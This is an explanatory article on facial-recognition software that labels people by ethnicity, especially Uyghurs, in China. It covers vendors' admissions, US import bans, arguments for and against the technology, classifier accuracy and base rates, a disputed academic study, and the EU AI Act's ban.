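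Hikvision later told the Danish newspaper Politiken that it had removed a "recognition function" through a firmware update (new software for the device), and that the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group". IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* objects that Hikvision gave no proof and may have meant an older function that only classified people as "ethnic minority" or not. An unnamed source had told the New York Times that Hikvision began phasing out minority recognition in 2018, yet the camera page dates from April 2019. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) contradicts the claim that the function is gone.

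Even so, Hikvision admitted that it had offered such a function, which Dahua has not done. Huawei acknowledged a test. Its partner Megvii said only that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", according to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), and would not discuss the test report on the record. The evidence against Dahua is about as strong as the evidence against Huawei and Megvii, since both include a passed test, but it covers a wider range of products, and Dahua has admitted less.

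### The response in the United States

The Security Industry Association, an American trade body, expelled Dahua in June 2021 under its code of ethics but did not publicly say which principle Dahua had broken. Dahua said the association had cited the Entity List and had gathered no evidence of its own, according to Campus Safety's *Security Industry Association Terminates Dahua's Membership for Violating Code of Ethics* (2021). If so, the expulsion provides no evidence beyond what is in the documents.

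The Entity List doesn't stop Americans from buying Dahua cameras, but other rules do, mostly on national security grounds. Since August 2020 buyers have been barred from spending federal money on Dahua equipment, though schools in Modesto, California, unaware of the ban, spent $362,000 of it on Dahua bus cameras that October. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned new Dahua models for uses such as public safety and guarding government buildings. In June 2026 it extended the import ban to older models for the same uses, effective from early July, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). Americans may keep using equipment they already own. Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has also barred any maker's devices that contain smart components from companies on its security list, according to Smalley's *FCC bans two devices with surveillance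 chips linked to Huawei* (2026).

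## Can classifying faces by ethnicity be defended on technical grounds?

Dahua denies targeting any ethnic group, but the technology could also be defended on the grounds that describing people's physical traits is an ordinary function of a camera. Other companies and an academic publisher have defended it in similar ways. Their arguments vary in quality, and a few of the good ones support something other than what Chinese police wanted.

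### Is ethnicity like glasses?

Police have good reasons to search video for a man with glasses and a red coat, and few people would object. One defence of classifying faces by ethnicity is that ethnicity is another trait that helps to narrow a search. Dahua made a similar argument about skin colour in July 2023, when it called skin colour analysis a "basic feature".

An earlier Dahua statement is hard to reconcile with this. The statement is undated, but it was most likely "How Dahua Approaches Facial Recognition Technology", a post to which the company referred readers in its December 2022 answers. Setiwaldi dates that post to 27 October 2022, ten days after IPVM reported on the four cameras. The statement divides the technology into two types. One recognises "generic features", such as eyeglasses or a motorcycle. The other maps a person's features to infer things about them, and Dahua's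 examples include phone unlocking and secure payment. Dahua discusses skin colour and ethnicity under this second type, rather than with eyeglasses, and admits the past research there.

Classifying faces by ethnicity differs from detecting glasses. If software wrongly labels a man as wearing glasses, anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake. IPVM argued in 2019 that glasses also have a well-defined place on the face, whereas a Uyghur classifier has to rely on subtle and unreliable differences. IPVM based this on its tests of other software and had not tested a Uyghur classifier.

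Software has to infer age from a picture, just as it infers ethnicity, and this poses a problem for Dahua's critics. The Shaanxi standard requires an age estimate and hardly anyone calls that persecution, so inference alone can't be what makes a label objectionable. But an age label approximates a fact about the body, and it is less clear what a "Uyghur" label approximates.

In China, ethnicity is a legal status that the state registers. Under rules from 2015, a person's registered ethnicity must match a parent's, and someone whose parents belong to different groups can apply once, between the ages of 18 and 20, to switch from one parent's ethnicity to the other's. A brother and sister with a Han father and a Uyghur mother can therefore have different ethnicities on their identity cards. No classifier could reliably get both right from their faces, because a face doesn't show which parent's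 ethnicity a person has registered.

Instead of using the register, developers can have people label faces by eye. In *Age, gender and fine-grained ethnicity prediction using convolutional neural networks*, a study of East Asian faces, online workers from East Asia judged whether each person looked Chinese, Japanese, Korean and so on. A classifier trained this way learns what the labellers think each group looks like, so it may reproduce their judgements very well and still be wrong about people's registered ethnicity or how they see themselves.

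### Do ethnicity labels make face recognition fairer?

Two Russian companies gave a better defence in 2021, after IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* found ethnicity or race functions in their documents. NtechLab, which supplies Moscow's camera network, said recognising ethnicity or gender helps to "avoid bias in facial recognition". VisionLabs said its "ethnicity estimator" tracked how well its face recognition worked for people of different races.

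Face recognition can confuse two strangers more often in some groups than in others, and a developer who doesn't compare error rates between groups won't notice. The comparison requires a group label for each test photo, but the developer can run it in a laboratory on a fixed set of photos, without having street cameras label passers-by.

The test doesn't need an ethnicity classifier either. VisionLabs cited a 2019 report on demographic effects by NIST, the US standards agency, as proof of its own quality. For that report, NIST took people's race or country of birth from the records that came with the photos. A classifier could still be useful where a photo collection has no such records, for example to check whether a training set contains enough faces from each group. But its mistakes could distort the result, and customers would not need the function in their product.

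VisionLabs said it had sold no licences for the estimator, and NtechLab said it had never delivered the function to a customer. If so, it is unclear why VisionLabs advertised the estimator in a product description and NtechLab put a "race" feature in its guide for integrating the software.

A related claim is that ethnicity makes recognition itself more accurate. Dahua suggested this "in theory" in its 2022 statement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, offer some evidence against it. They looked for the facial regions that best distinguish Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans, then tested them on a standard face recognition dataset. They concluded that the regions were "not suitable for general face recognition". This weakens the case for treating the two technologies as one project, but the study tested one older method, so it doesn't rule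 out that ethnicity labels could help in some other way.

### Don't police everywhere record appearance?

Police descriptions routinely mention race or skin colour, and American data formats allow for this. *SKNCodeType*, a Liquid Technologies reference page, shows an FBI data type for skin colour in the National Information Exchange Model, which US agencies use to share data. If an FBI code is acceptable, it seems unfair to condemn a Chinese one merely because it exists.

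That is a fair reply to anyone who objects to the field alone. But the field can hold an entry from any source, and it matters who gets a label and why. An officer who records a suspect's skin colour describes one person, usually because of a crime or an arrest, while an automatic classifier labels everyone who walks past, nearly all of whom have done nothing to interest the police. Sanmenxia's system ran 500,000 screenings in a month, more than any police force could do by hand.

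China differs less from other countries than critics sometimes suggest, though that doesn't make classifying faces by ethnicity a better idea. Caitlin Bishop of Privacy International, a campaign group, told Asher-Schapiro that police in New York, Italy and New Zealand, among others, had sought technology to filter faces by race or ethnicity. She thought, however, that no other country matched the scale and centralisation of China's approach.

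Drafters of a standard can also argue that they supply only a common format and don't decide whom police search for. Maya Wang, a China researcher at Human Rights Watch, rejected this defence of the standards IPVM published in 2021. "We're not talking about a standard for how long pencils should be," she said, and added that "this is not neutral technology".

Wang is right that drafters make choices. The attribute lists in other video standards don't include ethnicity, so somebody chose to include it in Shaanxi's face table.

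Liz O'Sullivan, who had worked on image labelling at the computer vision company Clarifai, raised a more practical concern. She told Asher-Schapiro that the standards might serve to organise data for training more powerful systems later. Developers need records that pair a face with an ethnicity code to train a classifier, and a common format would let them pool such records from thousands of cameras. If police filled in the code from identity cards, they would produce the labels with little extra work, instead of the thousands of hours that Healy estimated. If software filled it in, a new classifier would mostly learn the old one's mistakes. There is no evidence that anyone has used the records this way.

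### How accurate are the classifiers?

Published results vary a lot, partly because researchers measured different things.

Wang and colleagues used photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University, a university for ethnic minorities in north-eastern China. According to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, 100 students came from each of the three groups, and all were aged 18 to 22 and photographed in ideal light and pose. Software marked points on each face, and the researchers selected the distances between points that best separated the groups. They then drew three T-shaped regions around the most useful features. The best region, which included the eyes, nose and mouth, gave 78% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The dataset included no Han students, so this result doesn't show how well the method could pick Uyghurs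 out of a Han crowd.

*The Research of Chinese Ethnical Face Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) included Han faces as well as Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian ones. It reported an "average precision" of 75%, which may not mean that 75% of the labels were correct.

The most impressive figure, from Sichuan University in 2016, is a recognition rate of about 99% in tests that included sorting faces into Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese. *Anquan 安全*, the Xinjiang Documentation Project's catalogue at the University of British Columbia, reports this figure and says it is unclear whether the people pictured had consented. The faces came from cameras in railway stations and shopping malls, so they were closer to the images police would have than posed student portraits are. Because the image collection was private, outsiders can't easily check the result.

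The catalogue also lists XJU1, a face database from Xinjiang University with 7,683 images of 197 Uyghurs and 2,223 images of 57 Kazakhs. Its 93% success rate apparently refers to identifying individual faces rather than recognizing ethnicity.

All these results are from 2019 or earlier, and image classifiers have improved a great deal since. A system from 2026 may well be more accurate than the 70% that the ministry's unpublished draft required.

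### What 90% accuracy means on a street

Even a high accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose that 1,000,000 people walk past a city's cameras, 1,000 of them are Uyghur, and the software correctly labels 90% of the Uyghurs and 90% of everyone else. Hikvision advertised 90% accuracy, although its figure also covered other attributes.

The software flags 900 of the 1,000 Uyghurs. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 999,000 people, which is 99,900. Only 900 of the 100,800 people it flags are Uyghur. This share, called the classifier's precision, is about 0.9%.

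Precision is *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)), where *a* is the accuracy in both groups and *p* is the Uyghur share of passers-by. The last column of the table uses *p* = 45%, roughly the Uyghur share in Xinjiang.

| Accuracy in both groups | Uyghurs flagged, of 1,000 | Others wrongly flagged, of 999,000 | Precision | Precision if 45% are Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 700 | 299,700 | 0.2% | 66% |
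| 90% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% | 88% |
| 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% | 99.9% |

When the software flags someone as Uyghur, it would usually be right in Xinjiang but almost always wrong in an eastern city, where few Uyghurs live. The tenders and police trials outside Xinjiang were mostly in places with few Uyghurs. Nobody has published the real accuracy of Sanmenxia's system, but if it had been 90% accurate, its 500,000 screenings in a month would have produced about 50,000 wrong flags, or more than 1,600 a day.

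The example is simplified, because a real classifier rarely has the same error rate in both groups. Police can also raise the threshold. If the software then flagged only half the Uyghurs but just one in 1,000 other people, it would produce 500 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, a precision of 33%.

The label can be useful to police even when its precision is low. At 90% accuracy, a flagged person is still about nine times as likely to be Uyghur as a random passer-by, so the label reduces the number of faces to check with face recognition. Low precision mostly harms the people flagged by mistake.

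Tevian, another Russian company in IPVM's investigation, said that automatic racial profiling by police would be "frightful" but that classifiers were not precise enough for it. It conceded that this could change if the algorithms improved a lot. Any objection that rests on error loses force as accuracy improves. At 100% accuracy, the software in the example would flag 1,000 people, all of them Uyghurs, and the police would have a record of every Uyghur who had walked past.

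Objections to the purpose don't weaken in this way, because they are to the "Uyghur warning" itself, whatever technology produces it. James Leibold, an expert on ethnicity in China at La Trobe University in Australia, told the news site Coda Story that pre-emptive racial profiling violates the presumption of innocence. His objection would apply equally to a perfect classifier, which would profile more effectively, and to a system without a classifier, in which police took people's ethnicity from their identity records after a face match.

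### The campaign to retract the research

The study by Wang and colleagues attracted little attention until May 2019, when Os Keyes, a doctoral student, posted its abstract on Twitter. Since that year, Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, has pushed the publisher, Wiley, to retract the study. Moreau had already challenged genetics research on minorities in China. Springer Nature withdrew one paper he had flagged, which used DNA data from Han, Tibetans, Uyghurs and Hui, according to the South China Morning Post article *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback*.

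Wiley defended the face study in November 2019. It said the article was about "a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that the field gains when researchers look beyond white faces. The second point is a good argument for testing face recognition on more kinds of people. But this study was about telling ethnic groups apart, and its results did not help with general face recognition.

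The technology is also hard to separate from its application. Needham reports for Reuters that the study cited "great application potential" for face recognition at borders, in customs checks and in public security. IPVM missed this when it wrote that the study gave no detailed purpose beyond a possible use in anthropology. Still, Coda Story found no evidence that Xinjiang's police or surveillance companies had directly applied the results.

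The formal objections to the study concerned consent and data. One of its co-authors, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Australia. In August 2021 Curtin found that he had failed to get informed consent from the students or the ethical approvals he needed, and asked for a retraction. Belot (2021) reported in *Curtin University lobbies for retraction of unethical AI study* that Curtin had asked several times without success.

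In January 2022, Wiley added a note under the study's own title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), in which it removed Curtin's name but said that Dalian Minzu University had given ethics and consent approval. But according to documents that IPVM obtained, the approval letter dates from two months after the study was submitted, and the undated, unsigned consent form did not tell students that the research was about identifying ethnic groups.

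The date of the photographs is also in doubt. The authors said they took them in 2014, but in *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024), Wiley's journal noted that images from the same dataset had apparently appeared in a 2010 paper and that the authors had not cleared this up. At that point, the journal kept its warning to readers and did not retract the study. The IEEE, an engineering society that publishes research, retracted a separate study based on the same faces. It said it did so because the database no longer existed and the authors had not answered its question about consent.

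Moreau also asked IPVM whether anyone needs models that track groups as vulnerable as Tibetans and Uyghurs, and called the view that technology is neutral "moral disengagement". The journals did not adopt this broader objection. Researchers could meet every formal complaint in a new study, with proper consent forms and clearly dated photographs, and still train the same classifier.

### Where others have drawn the line

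AxxonSoft, a Moscow video software company, had listed "Mongoloid", "Negroid", "Caucasoid" and "East Indian" as ethnicities in its guide for programmers. When IPVM asked about this in 2021, AxxonSoft said it had inadvertently included ethnicity classification with other companies' software and that the function did not fit its ethical standards. By 12 July it said it had disabled the function.

AxxonSoft continued to sell face recognition, which weakens the claim that ethnicity is an essential part of the product. It named Tevian and VisionLabs as its suppliers. Tevian had told IPVM that ethnicity recognition was mostly a "check mark" in a list of features and that it didn't know which partners used it. A seller can evidently pass the function on to customers without anyone having asked for it. IPVM and Reuters could not confirm that Russian police used any of these companies' ethnicity functions.

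Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of systems that categorise individual people from their biometric data to infer their race. The ban also covers inferences about political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. It applies however accurate the classifier is.

But the ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which leaves room for the bias testing that VisionLabs described. It also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, those words could let police sort faces by almost anything, but the Act's introductory text gives hair colour and eye colour as examples, which suggests a narrower reading. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes,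 or to those built solely for scientific research. Its definition of a categorisation system also excludes functions that are a minor and technically necessary part of another commercial service.

The ban mentions "race" but not ethnic origin, whereas EU data protection law mentions both. A seller might therefore argue that "Uyghur" is not a race, or that a skin colour label only describes skin. The second argument would be hard to make for a camera that sorts people into "yellow", "black" and "white", because those are old racial categories that describe skin colour poorly. The Act applies to systems sold or used in the EU, or whose results are used there, so it does not stop Chinese police from using ethnicity recognition in China.
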